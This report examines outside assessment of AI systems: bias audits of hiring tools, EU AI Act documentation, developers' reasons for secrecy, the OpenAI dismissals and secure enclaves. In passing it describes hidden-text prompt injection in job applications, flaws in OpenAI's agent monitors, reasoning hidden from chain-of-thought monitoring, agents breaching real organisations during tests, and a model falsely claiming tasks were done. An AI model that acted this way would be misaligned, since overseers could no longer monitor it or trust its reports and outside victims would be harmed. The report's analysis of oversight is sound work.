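It is less clear whether a narrower scope makes an assessment worse. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had more transcripts than they could read, and more material would not have helped without more time or better tools. An assessor with one precise question, four months and the relevant records may reach a firmer conclusion than one who can examine anything for a week. But an agreed scope covers only the problems someone thought of beforehand. Von Arx values interviews for this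 reason, because employees tell assessors what they are missing. A company could keep the precise questions and still set aside some time for assessors to follow their own leads.

Embedded assessment has also done little so far to solve the supply problem that DSIT described. Assessors who spend months inside a developer learn how it makes its models, which is the knowledge that DSIT said suppliers lack. But only a handful of organisations get this access, and OpenAI or Anthropic chooses them. Other assurance firms will learn only what remains in the published reports after redaction, and the monitoring exercise shows that a public version can omit much of what is in the private one.

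The list of requests and refusals that Transluce publishes after the six weeks end in January 2027 should be the first test of OpenAI's promise to deepen access. The follow-up assessment planned for the same year, with broader access to models and tests, would allow a direct comparison.

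## What can an assessor see when the audited firm did not build the model?

Few assessors will ever work inside OpenAI or Anthropic. Most assurance firms work for deployers, such as banks, hospitals and recruiters, whose products often run on a model that another company trained. Sometimes a third company pays to use the developer's model, builds a product around it and sells that product to the deployer. The EU's AI Act calls a company that builds a model into its own system a downstream provider.

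Access shrinks at each step of this chain. The developer can examine everything about the model. The company in the middle usually has an API, which lets its software send text to the model and receive replies. The deployer may have only a login to the finished product. An assessor can ask a deployer for everything it has, but that won't include information the deployer never received. A promise of confidentiality might persuade a nervous client to share its own files, but it would not give the assessor access to the developer's files.

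The DRCF's *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024) draws on interviews with assurance providers, who stressed how hard it is to get access to clients' systems and data, especially when a third-party developer supplied the AI. They suggested some of the same reasons for this as the government's roadmap. The DRCF does not count how many audits this stopped or weakened. An earlier DRCF discussion paper, on the UK government's website, found that lack of access particularly affected academics and non-profits, who often have no client to give them access.

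The providers described three ways around the problem. Some second staff to the client's team, some work on the client's systems remotely, and some make sure that the client's contract with its supplier gives the assessor access. Secondments and remote work give access to the client's own systems. A contract can give access to information held by the supplier, but the client has to negotiate the clause before it buys. A hospital may well get one from a small software company that wants its business. The software company would then need a similar clause from the model's developer, which has many other customers and may have less reason to agree.

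### A recruitment tool built on a commercial model

Suppose a recruitment agency has written a tool that scores job applications from 0 to 100. The tool sends each application to a commercial language model, along with the job description and a page of instructions. The model returns a score and a short explanation, and the agency interviews everyone who scores at least 70. The agency hires an assessor to find out whether the tool treats candidates differently by race, and promises to share everything it has.

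| | What the agency can provide | What only the developer has |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Past applications and scores; a test copy of the tool | Its internal test results; versions of the model without safeguards |
| Workings | The instructions, the pass mark, and records of each step if the tool keeps them | Weights and activations |
| Origins | Any examples the agency used to adapt the model | Training data; instructions to the people who rated answers |
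| Changes | A history of its own instructions and settings | What it altered between versions, and why |
| Decisions | Who approved the tool, complaints, cases where staff overruled a score | Records of the decision to release the model, and of incidents with other customers |

The assessor can measure a difference between groups without the developer's help. If 30% of white candidates and 21% of Black candidates score at least 70, the impact ratio is 0.70, the second rate divided by the first. US federal enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. An assessor can learn a lot from outcome records if there are enough of them. Stanford's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) reports that an analysis of 4 million applications from an AI screening tool found bias against Black and Asian candidates.

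A low ratio does not prove that the tool responds to race, because the groups may differ in experience or qualifications. To test this, the assessor can submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the name or another sign of race. If the scores differ, the cause may be the agency's instructions or the model. To find out which, the assessor can reword the instructions and send the same applications to another company's model. If the gap remains after every rewording but disappears with the other model, it probably comes from the original model. The agency could then switch models, or remove names from the applications, without learning why the original model behaved as it did. The bias experiment described earlier, in which access to a model's internals barely improved estimates of a gap between groups, also suggests that the assessor loses little by not having that access.

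Other questions are harder to answer without information from the developer. A candidate could hide white text on a white page telling the model to give a high score. The assessor can try a few hundred tricks like this, but the developer may have tried many thousands and may know which ones still work. The agency also can't say whether the developer trained the model on past hiring decisions, and knowing this would help the assessor decide which biases to test for.

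The agency's own records may also be too few to support a conclusion, even if it shares all of them. With 100 candidates in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of eight percentage points between pass rates.

### An audit of a real interviewing tool

*Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026), by the American audit firm BABL AI, describes the firm's audit of a similar product, Eightfold AI's AI Interviewer. The product uses language models to question candidates and score their answers. New York City requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated tools that substantially assist hiring decisions.

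Eightfold ran the bias tests itself. BABL AI's auditors read documents, interviewed staff, watched some of the analysis and inspected samples of the test data. They concluded, with reasonable assurance, that the testing and the results met their criteria, but state that they did not certify the tool as free of bias.

Eightfold had too little data on race from real interviews, so it used a language model to simulate candidates, 238 for each of seven groups. The lowest impact ratio was 0.96. Only the candidates' names indicated their race, and BABL AI warns that real interviews may differ. The real tool transcribes speech, and a test that varies only names can't show whether it transcribes some accents less accurately. For gender, Eightfold used real interviews and found almost identical results for men and women, but it included only 1,645 candidates and left out 1,235 whose gender was unknown.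 It also measured the share of each group scoring at or above the overall median, which could miss a gap among the highest scorers.

BABL AI does not state in its summary who built the language models or which versions Eightfold used, though the auditors may know. If another company built them, BABL AI lists no procedure that required that company's help. Eightfold tested the most common job descriptions with the default interview questions and scoring criteria, but employers can change all three. An employer that writes its own criteria is therefore relying on an audit of a different set-up.

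Even audits like this are uncommon. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that interviewed 17 practitioners and experts about the New York law, found only about 20 employers in the city that had completed and published one.

### The Singapore pilot

The largest organised trial of this kind of work took place in Singapore. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025) describes how the foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a Singapore government agency, matched 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers examined applications that used generative AI, including an airport's chatbot, a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports and a bank's tool for drafting emails to wealthy clients. All but one were already in use, some with a limited group. Deployers most often listed inaccurate answers as a risk (15 of the 17 cases), followed by harmful content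 and breaches of rules for the particular use (nine cases each).

| Difficulty | Cases (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Finding or generating relevant test data | 13 |
| Access to the application through an API, or its speed and capacity | 5 |
| Confidentiality, privacy and security | 5 |
| No detailed view of the steps inside the application | 4 |
| Access to human experts in the subject | 4 |
| Getting repeatable results | 3 |

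Most of these difficulties arose on the deployer's side. Although these deployers had volunteered to be tested, confidentiality sometimes kept testers from relevant data, the instructions given to the model, or even the application itself. Lack of access to the underlying model is not on the list. That is weak evidence that testers don't need such access, because the pilot's rules directed them to test the application and not just the model. But it does suggest that assessors could do much more for deployers even if developers disclosed nothing more.

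An assessor can see more when the client cooperates, as with the hospital's tool, which extracted key facts from patients' reports and then recommended follow-up care based on medical guidelines. The tester, Softserve, first compared the final output with answers set by a medical expert. It then checked whether the extracted facts were right, and separately worked out which recommendation those facts implied under the guidelines. If the tool recommended the wrong follow-up after a colonoscopy, Softserve could tell whether the tool had miscounted the polyps or misapplied the guideline. This required access to the steps inside the hospital's application but not to the model's weights.

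Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases, and many of the projects took 50 to 100 hours in total. Tests of that size can't rule out rare failures. To have a 99.99% chance of catching at least one failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, a tester needs about 92,000 prompts. In a guest article in the foundation's report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI, one of the testing firms, estimates that it takes about 10,000, but that many prompts would catch such a failure only about 63% of the time. Limits on how fast an application can answer therefore matter more than the pilot's small tests might suggest.

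The foundation did not ask to see the test results, so it can't say how many applications failed or whether better access would have revealed more faults. The pilot's successor, described in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), also covers applications, not the underlying models, and the results stay confidential between deployer and tester. Confidentiality probably makes it easier to recruit deployers, but other assessors learn less from each test.

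### When the developer changes the model after the audit

An audit describes a tool at one moment. BABL AI's opinion holds as of 29 June 2026 and rests on tests that Eightfold ran in May, but New York's rule lets an employer rely on an audit for up to a year. In that time, the developer of a commercial model may withdraw the version that a tool uses, or change the model or its filters under the same name.

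Suppose that at the time of the audit 30% of the recruitment agency's white candidates and 27% of its Black candidates passed, an impact ratio of 0.90. Two months later the developer replaces the model with one that weighs some part of the applications differently. The pass rate for white candidates doesn't change, but the rate for Black candidates falls to 22%, which lowers the ratio to 0.73. The agency has changed nothing, so its change history, which the assessor would normally check, has no new entry. The agency may still be showing customers the old audit.

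The agency can partly protect itself by keeping a few hundred applications from the audit, running them through the tool every week and calling the assessor if the scores change. This works only if the agency knows how much scores vary when the tool has not changed. AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025), a case study from the Singapore pilot, describes this difficulty with a tool that scores interview answers. The tester, Fairly AI, found that the model's variability and drift made it hard to decide how often to repeat a test, so it ran the scoring several times and calculated the minimum number of runs it needed. The stored applications also reveal only changes that affect them, so a new weakness to hidden text would go unnoticed unless some of them contained hidden text.

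If the developer offers a fixed version of the model, the agency can stay on it until the developer withdraws it. The agency should record which version produced each score, but only the developer knows what changed between versions. An assessor who learned that an update affected only how the model handles images could repeat a few tests. Without that information, the assessor has to repeat the whole audit or hope that the old result still holds.

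### What the EU AI Act gives to those who build on a model

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that build the models into their own systems. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this information is meant to help the companies understand a model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own obligations under the Act. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum content, which includes the tasks and kinds of system the model is meant for, the rules on acceptable use, the release date, how the developer distributes the model, how it works with other software and hardware, and the type and origin of the training data.

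The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers includes a template, the *Model Documentation Form*, that shows who should receive each item. Developers should give downstream providers their items without being asked, but they provide the items meant for regulators only when the EU's AI Office requests them. Companies that sign the code also commit to keeping the documentation up to date, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

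In the recruitment example, these documents might show the assessor that the developer never intended the model to rank people, or that its training data came mostly from one country. Annex XII does not require the developer to share its test results, so the assessor would not learn from it how the model did on the developer's tests for bias or hidden instructions. The documents would be most useful for deciding what to test.

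The assessor is not a recipient of the documents and has to get them from a client. The agency in the example would have them if it sold its tool in the EU, because it built the tool itself. A bank that bought the same tool would be a deployer, not a downstream provider, so its assessor would have to ask the bank's supplier. A British company that sells only in Britain has no right to the documents under EU law, though a developer may choose to give them to all its customers.

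A client that adapts a model may have to write some documentation itself. Under the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, a company that becomes a model's provider by modifying it has to document only the modification. If the agency fine-tuned a model heavily enough to count as its provider, the assessor could expect a good account of the applications it used for fine-tuning, but not of the data the original developer used.

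### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. If the agency had built its tool on one of these models, the assessor would have white-box access without asking anyone and could run as many tests as the available computers allowed. The agency could also keep using the same file for as long as it liked, so nobody could change the model after the audit without the agency knowing. This assumes that the agency runs the model on its own machines. If a hosting company runs it instead, that company controls the file and its settings, and the assessor again depends on a supplier.

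The weights don't show how the developer made the model, and the training data, the instructions to raters and the internal test results often remain private. Users of open models may even receive less documentation than users of closed ones. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a law firm's guide, notes that the duty to inform downstream providers does not apply to models released under a free and open-source licence. The exemption excludes models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, and developers of exempt models still have to publish a summary of their training content. An assessor could therefore have all of a model's weights but know less about its intended uses than a customer of a closed model.

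An assessor may test only a model's outputs even when the audited firm has the model in-house. Fairly AI tested an interview-scoring tool from Mind Interview, a Taiwanese company that used no external foundation model to score candidates. Fairly AI gave invented candidates of different sexes and races the same answers and compared their scores, checked that good answers scored above average and bad ones below, and compared the scores with those from a small OpenAI model. None of the tests it lists examined the scoring model's weights or activations. The outputs were enough to show whether scores differed by sex or race and whether good answers scored higher than bad ones.

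## Why do developers hold information back?

A developer can usually decline to show information to an assessor. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, September 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Developers have several reasons for withholding information, some of them good.

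One way to judge a developer's reason for withholding information is to ask who would be harmed if it got out. Releasing a working method for making a model write malware would harm the public. Releasing a cheaper way to train a model would reduce the company's lead over its rivals. Releasing a record of a manager overruling a safety warning might expose the company to embarrassment or a lawsuit, but would probably benefit the public. One internal test report can contain all three, so a company that withholds the whole report can truthfully say that it contains dangerous material, even if it is more worried about the record of the manager's decision.

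### Trade secrets and copying

Developers spend heavily on finding out which training methods work, and a rival that learned this would save the cost of the failed attempts. Some of these findings can be stated in a sentence, so an assessor could remember one without copying a file. A confidentiality agreement gives limited protection because a developer could rarely prove that a rival got an idea from an assessor rather than developing it independently.

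Developers seem to worry that assessors might take proprietary information to rivals. Two people familiar with negotiations over embedded assessment described this fear, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published on 13 October 2026. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the assessors work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. People also move between assessors and developers. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, mention in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research before joining OpenAI, and that Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning to the company.

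The usual reply to concerns about secrecy is that companies regularly share secrets with outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists financial auditors, potential acquirers, product-testing laboratories and penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems. Potential acquirers are the strongest example, because one may be a direct competitor that learns a lot about the business and then abandons the deal. The comparison is imperfect, since a training method may stay useful to a rival for longer than last year's accounts. The paper recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and auditing, which would reduce the risk without restricting auditors' access.

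A harder case is information that is both a valuable secret and important for judging risk. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", including to its offices and internal tools. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic said its employees should share information with METR except in some categories, including "model architectures", which Anthropic considered likely to leak.

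An architecture is the design of a model, such as how its layers connect. Some designs may let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would leave less in the chain of thought to monitor. According to the Journal, workers at AI companies discussed efforts to build such models in the summer of 2026. An assessor who knew nothing about the design could still measure how much a finished model's chain of thought reveals, but would struggle to say why it reveals less than the previous model's did, or whether the next model's will reveal even less. Anthropic's fear of leaks may be sincere, but the exclusion could still remove some of the information METR would need to judge whether people can keep supervising these models.

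### Who decides what an assessor may publish

The same worry about secrets led to a dispute over publication. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' two sources said both companies were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. One person said Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have shifted by 8 October.

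Both companies disputed at least part of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve the full text of reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

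The companies concede a good deal in their own answers, which are firmer evidence than the anonymous sources. A right to approve a report is much broader than a right to remove trade secrets from it. Reuters does not say whether Anthropic treats Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, as a new firm. OpenAI has also departed from its standard practice at least once recently. CNA reported that METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions in the summer's monitoring exercise. OpenAI agreed to those terms before its September promises, so the terms may reflect an older policy.

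If the company alone decides what is confidential, it can easily use secrecy as cover, because readers can't tell whether it removed a training method or an embarrassing finding. OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo separates the two on paper by ruling out the redaction of a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But the company still makes the first judgement, and an assessor who contests it may worry about losing the next contract. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their access "comes at a cost". In an open letter issued in September and since signed by more than 200 researchers, evaluators ask for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

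### Theft of weights and other security risks

If someone steals a model's weights, the developer can't withdraw or update the stolen copy or cut off a dangerous user, and the thief can fine-tune away the safeguards. Each outsider with an account adds a password that someone might steal, and a small non-profit may have weaker security than the developer. Security is a stronger reason to withhold access than trade secrets because the harm from a theft would reach far beyond the company.

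Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, set out the risks in detail for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, after consulting 39 experts. They list seven:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering with it
- ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

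They rate each risk for six kinds of access, from sending queries to seeing training data and computing infrastructure. The ratings are indicative and come from expert discussion, not a count of incidents. Google supported the project, and AI companies took part in the workshops, though the authors state that their views are not necessarily Google's.

Hurel and colleagues argue that poorly mapped risks and a lack of common standards hold evaluation back, because developers restrict access for fear of what might happen and evaluators then lack what they need. They propose ordinary security rules, such as giving each person only the access the task requires and ending it on a fixed date, rather than keeping outsiders out.

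The risk of theft is a good reason to refuse an assessor a copy of the weights, but a poor reason to refuse meeting minutes, a conversation with an engineer or the scoring programs used in training, none of which contain the weights. It is also a weaker reason when the assessor works on the company's premises and machines, as METR and Redwood did. A developer that cites security for every refusal is probably also protecting something else.

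Some documents need protection for security reasons, at least for a time. For example, publishing the flaws that METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitors before OpenAI had fixed them could have helped someone exploit them. The reason for withholding such flaws weakens once they are fixed and someone has checked the fix.

### When a test does the damage

Tests of hacking ability carry their own risk. The assessor gives a capable model an attacker's tools, often with its safety filters off, and tells it to break into a practice network. If someone mistakenly leaves that network connected to the internet, the model may attack a real organisation. When an outside firm runs the test, the developer may not control the environment and may learn of an attack late.

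After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which began in one of OpenAI's own tests, further security incidents involved models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. On 31 August it announced a temporary halt to external cyber evaluations, and it also paused some of its own riskier training.

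A halt like this protects organisations that a badly configured test might hit next, but while it lasts, outsiders learn less about models' hacking abilities, which are among those that worry people most. The danger comes from how a test is set up, whoever runs it. Keeping every outsider away from OpenAI would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and outsiders helped work out what the agents had done. A company that resumed its own hacking tests but kept refusing other people's would be using the danger as a pretext.

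### Personal data

Developers hold some information back to protect people's privacy. Assessors often want to see what people really ask a model, but those conversations can include medical worries, legal problems and confessions that users did not expect an auditor to read. Removing names does not always protect them, because someone who describes an unusual illness, a small town and a job may be easy to identify. Data protection law also limits what a company may share. Training data raises a similar problem if it includes pages about private individuals.

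Protecting users' privacy benefits the public, but it is a reason to withhold only some of the material that assessors ask for. It doesn't apply to records of automated training runs in which no user took part, and it hardly applies to release checklists or training code. An assessor who needs only the share of requests that concern malware doesn't need to see the requests, if there is some way to trust the figure. Personal data has not been prominent in the arguments of 2026. In Reuters' account of the negotiations, the companies are concerned about trade secrets, and users' privacy does not come up.

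### Legal exposure

An audit turns warnings scattered across messages and people's memories into a clear, dated finding by a credible outsider. If the company releases the model anyway and someone is harmed, that finding may be the best evidence that the company knew of the danger. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company not to commission an audit, or to limit what the auditor can see.

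Developers face a real risk of being sued. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". ITPro does not report that California relied on an outside assessor's findings, and nobody has shown that fear of lawsuits led a developer to refuse a particular request. But a company would be unlikely to give this reason in public, because that would suggest there was something to find. It could cite confidentiality instead.

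Some of the information assessors want is what a company's lawyers would least like to hand over. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a 29 October letter to OpenAI from twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives. The lawmakers write that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. They add that OpenAI did not mention these warnings in August, when it replied to an earlier letter from one of the lawmakers. An assessor with access to governance records might have found the warnings.

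A company that refuses an audit still has such records, and a court can often order it to produce them. Refusing therefore mostly protects the company, and perhaps only for a while. But the public also has an interest in limiting the legal risk of audits. If every honest audit were used against the company in a lawsuit, companies would commission fewer of them, and the least careful might commission none. Legal protection is easier to defend for the act of auditing than for a company that ignored the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends targeted protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow best practice and the protection doesn't leave a gap in liability.

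### Staff time and delay

The engineers who can answer an assessor's questions are often also fixing the model before release. If a four-week assessment delayed the release, the developer could lose much of the short lead that a top model usually has. A company that accepted this delay while its rivals did not would be at a competitive disadvantage.

Hosting outside assessors can take longer than a company expects. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI planned two days for outside investigators but needed six, partly because the data it supplied had gaps. A company with better-organized records would spend less time hosting assessors.

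Time pressure also affects a company's own checks. When the two employees raised concerns about monitoring, executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to the lawmakers' letter, which cites The New York Times. If that is accurate, an outsider had little chance of getting an extra two weeks. The wish to avoid delay is mainly commercial, and a rule that applied to every developer would weaken it, because no company would fall behind its competitors by complying.

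### Not knowing what an assessor needs

A firm may also hold back because nobody has told it what to share. The UK government's roadmap describes a fear of oversharing, which is sensible because a recruitment agency that sends an auditor its entire customer database, when a sample of scores would do, creates a new risk for its customers. The planned guidelines on information sharing should help, although the government has promised only to "explore levers" for putting them into practice.

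Frontier developers also make a version of this argument. When Anthropic announced its arrangement with Faculty, it said there were "as yet, no standards" for what embedded evaluators should see, as CNBC (2026) reported. But the leading developers can't claim they don't know what access assessors want, because assessors have published detailed lists. When OpenAI agreed to a narrower scope than METR had proposed, it knew what METR wanted and had other reasons for not providing all of it.

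The uncertainty can be greater for individual employees, who have to decide in the middle of a conversation whether an assessor may hear something.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak, OpenAI's contact for METR, and Balesni had both worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

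OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information, and denies that raising safety concerns had anything to do with it. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR the researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company's research leaders said their investigation had found more than the researchers' letter describes. OpenAI has not said publicly what else it found.

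The Wall Street Journal gives the fullest account of what led up to the dismissals. OpenAI suspected the three employees of leaking information about the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher. Its investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research and one of the three outsiders who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to Balesni. Security staff asked the employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Greenblatt. OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to reporters.

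Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI tied their dismissals to their contact with evaluators. Korbak says a manager told him, without details and not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). He believes the real cause was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning (The Indian Express, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*). Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI instead cited her access to an executive's email, which she had needed for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

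Outsiders can't settle this without OpenAI's evidence, and both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a rule on confidential information while doing authorised work with an assessor, especially if the rule is unclear. Korbak and colleagues say the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies as it went along. KJZZ paraphrases OpenAI as saying the mishandling "went beyond" work with evaluators, which suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint.

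The dismissals could reduce what assessors learn whichever account is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be natural among people who don't know which conversation led to their colleagues' dismissal. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. That did not happen, and METR was among the four organisations that signed agreements in November.

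Their letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and the company said it agreed with their recommendations. The November terms limit Apollo's conversations with staff. These limits give employees a clearer rule, but also let the company choose whom assessors hear from first.

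## Can sensitive information be checked without being handed over?

Several of the reasons developers give for secrecy are objections to letting a copy of sensitive material leave their control. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to let an assessor get answers from the material without taking it away or, in some cases, even seeing it. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025), Tlaie and Farrell describe the aim as controlling the flow of information so that only authorised people receive it, and they receive only what a check requires.

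Assessors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a set of questions loses much of its value once the developer has seen it. The questions may end up in training data, and the next model may then score well from memory. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of the 31 models tested. An assurance firm that tests a closed model through an ordinary API sends its questions to the developer in readable form and has to trust the developer not to keep them.

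### Company rooms, company laptops and divided work

The simplest method is for the assessor to work in the developer's building and on its machines, as METR and Redwood did during the monitoring exercise at OpenAI, so that no files leave. This protects the developer from thieves who would otherwise attack the assessor. Tlaie and Farrell list ways a remote assessment can go wrong and rate each from 1 to 5 on how capable the attacker must be and how far the threat depends on malicious intent. An evaluator carelessly storing login details in an unsecured place scores 3 for capability and 2 for intent. A government-backed group breaking into the evaluator's systems to steal the model's weights scores 5 on both.

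An assessor who inspects sensitive material in a room at the developer's offices can still remember a training method. The room also protects the developer's information but not the assessor's, because the developer can record every file the assessor opens and every test the assessor runs on its machines. The assessor has to travel and spend time on site, and the developer has to provide desks, escorts and staff. A small firm with clients in several countries could not do this often.

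Tlaie and Farrell call on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". Their assessment partly concerns inspections across borders, which governments may treat as espionage. AI also has no international body with the role that the International Atomic Energy Agency has for nuclear sites. In the meantime, they recommend voluntary visits. These now take place, but only by the few organisations that developers invite.

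A developer can also divide the work so that no assessor sees everything. One person might read the training data, another might examine the model's activations, and a third might receive only their findings and write the report. Tlaie and Farrell propose assigning roles in this way to reduce sabotage and error in remote evaluations. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 have a similar effect, whether or not that was their purpose, because each of the four organisations sees a different part of the company's work.

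Dividing work among assessors can hide problems, because some evidence makes sense only in combination. Suppose one assessor notices that a model sometimes claims to have finished a task when it hasn't, and another notices that a scoring program never checks whether the task is finished. Each might consider their own observation minor. Someone has to be able to combine the two and, if they seem related, go back to the underlying material.

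### Sending the analysis to the model

A developer can use an interface to give an assessor de facto white-box access, which means the assessor can compute with the weights but can't copy them. The assessor submits an analysis, and the developer's computers run it and return the result. For the earlier example of a classifier that tries to guess a user's politics from the model's activations, the assessor could submit a program that collects the activations from one layer while the model answers 2,000 questions, trains the classifier on them and returns its accuracy. Tlaie and Farrell propose controlled interfaces for outside evaluations of general-purpose models. They name two tools that researchers already use to examine the internals of large models remotely, NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric.

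How much the developer reveals depends on what the interface returns. A single accuracy figure reveals almost nothing about the model's design, while activations reveal much more. If the interface gives detailed answers and doesn't limit requests, someone who sends many systematic queries may be able to reconstruct sensitive parts of the model. Developers can restrict the kinds of analysis they accept, but every restriction rules out analyses an assessor might have wanted to run.

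The assessor still has to rely on the developer, which receives the questions, runs the program and reports the answer. In one experiment by Goyal and colleagues, a developer secretly swapped cases, and an auditor who saw only the answers could not detect the swap at all. A secure enclave is meant to hide the questions from the developer and prevent it from tampering with the test.

### How a secure enclave works

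A secure enclave is a protected environment inside a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. The chip creates a new key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. A technician at the data centre who read the memory directly would find only scrambled data.

The chip also has to prove what it is running. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a signing key, and publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the software loads, the system computes a hash of each layer, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs these hashes, and the signed report is called a hardware attestation. Unlike the company attestation that Apollo needs before it can publish an OpenAI employee's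 remarks, it relies on evidence from the chip rather than a developer's word.

A fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows which program it belongs to. If the program's source is public and always builds into exactly the same file, anyone can rebuild it and compare fingerprints. A small assurance firm can rely on someone it trusts to do this, since every correct rebuild produces the same fingerprint.

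Suppose an assessor wants to put 3,000 secret questions to a developer's secret model. The procedure that Trask and colleagues describe would go roughly like this:

1. One side rents a machine with an enclave and starts it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. Each side asks the enclave for its signed fingerprints and compares them with the expected ones. The request includes a fresh number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
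3. If the fingerprints match, the developer sends in the model and the code that runs it, and the assessor sends in the questions and the code that marks the answers. Both travel encrypted, and only the enclave can open them.
4. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it. The enclave will not run the test until both have done so.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed result, such as "the model complied with 4 of 3,000 requests", to whichever side the two have agreed on. It then shuts down and erases the rest.

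The review in step 4 is awkward because the code may be a trade secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out the sensitive lines. Secret model code consists of basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, which anyone can find in open-source software. The review software checks that the hidden lines use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The assessor doesn't learn how the developer has combined the operations, but can be confident that the hidden lines won't leak the questions.

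This protects the model from the assessor and the questions from the developer. It also protects both from the cloud company that owns the machine, unless that company colludes with the chip maker. Both sides still have to trust the chip maker, because some of the chip's lowest-level software is closed. Researchers have found ways around enclaves on earlier chips, for example by inferring secrets from physical side effects of a computation, such as how long it takes.

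The attestation covers the software, so it doesn't show that the developer loaded the model it sells. To establish that, the agreed program would also have to release a fingerprint of the weights for comparison with the public model's fingerprint.

### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the experiment in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, for the institute's secret questions. The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100, a chip for AI work, in Microsoft's cloud.

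Each organisation also supplied an invented version of its material in the same format as the original. A researcher used these mock versions to write the test without seeing either original. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code, the enclave ran it, and the researcher received the result.

With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the test. The write-up reports this timing as its main result and gives no finding about GPT-2. Its criteria also included how long each organisation took to get internal permission to take part, but it doesn't report those times. They would have been more informative, because a company's lawyers would probably need more than half an hour to approve a test on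 a secret model.

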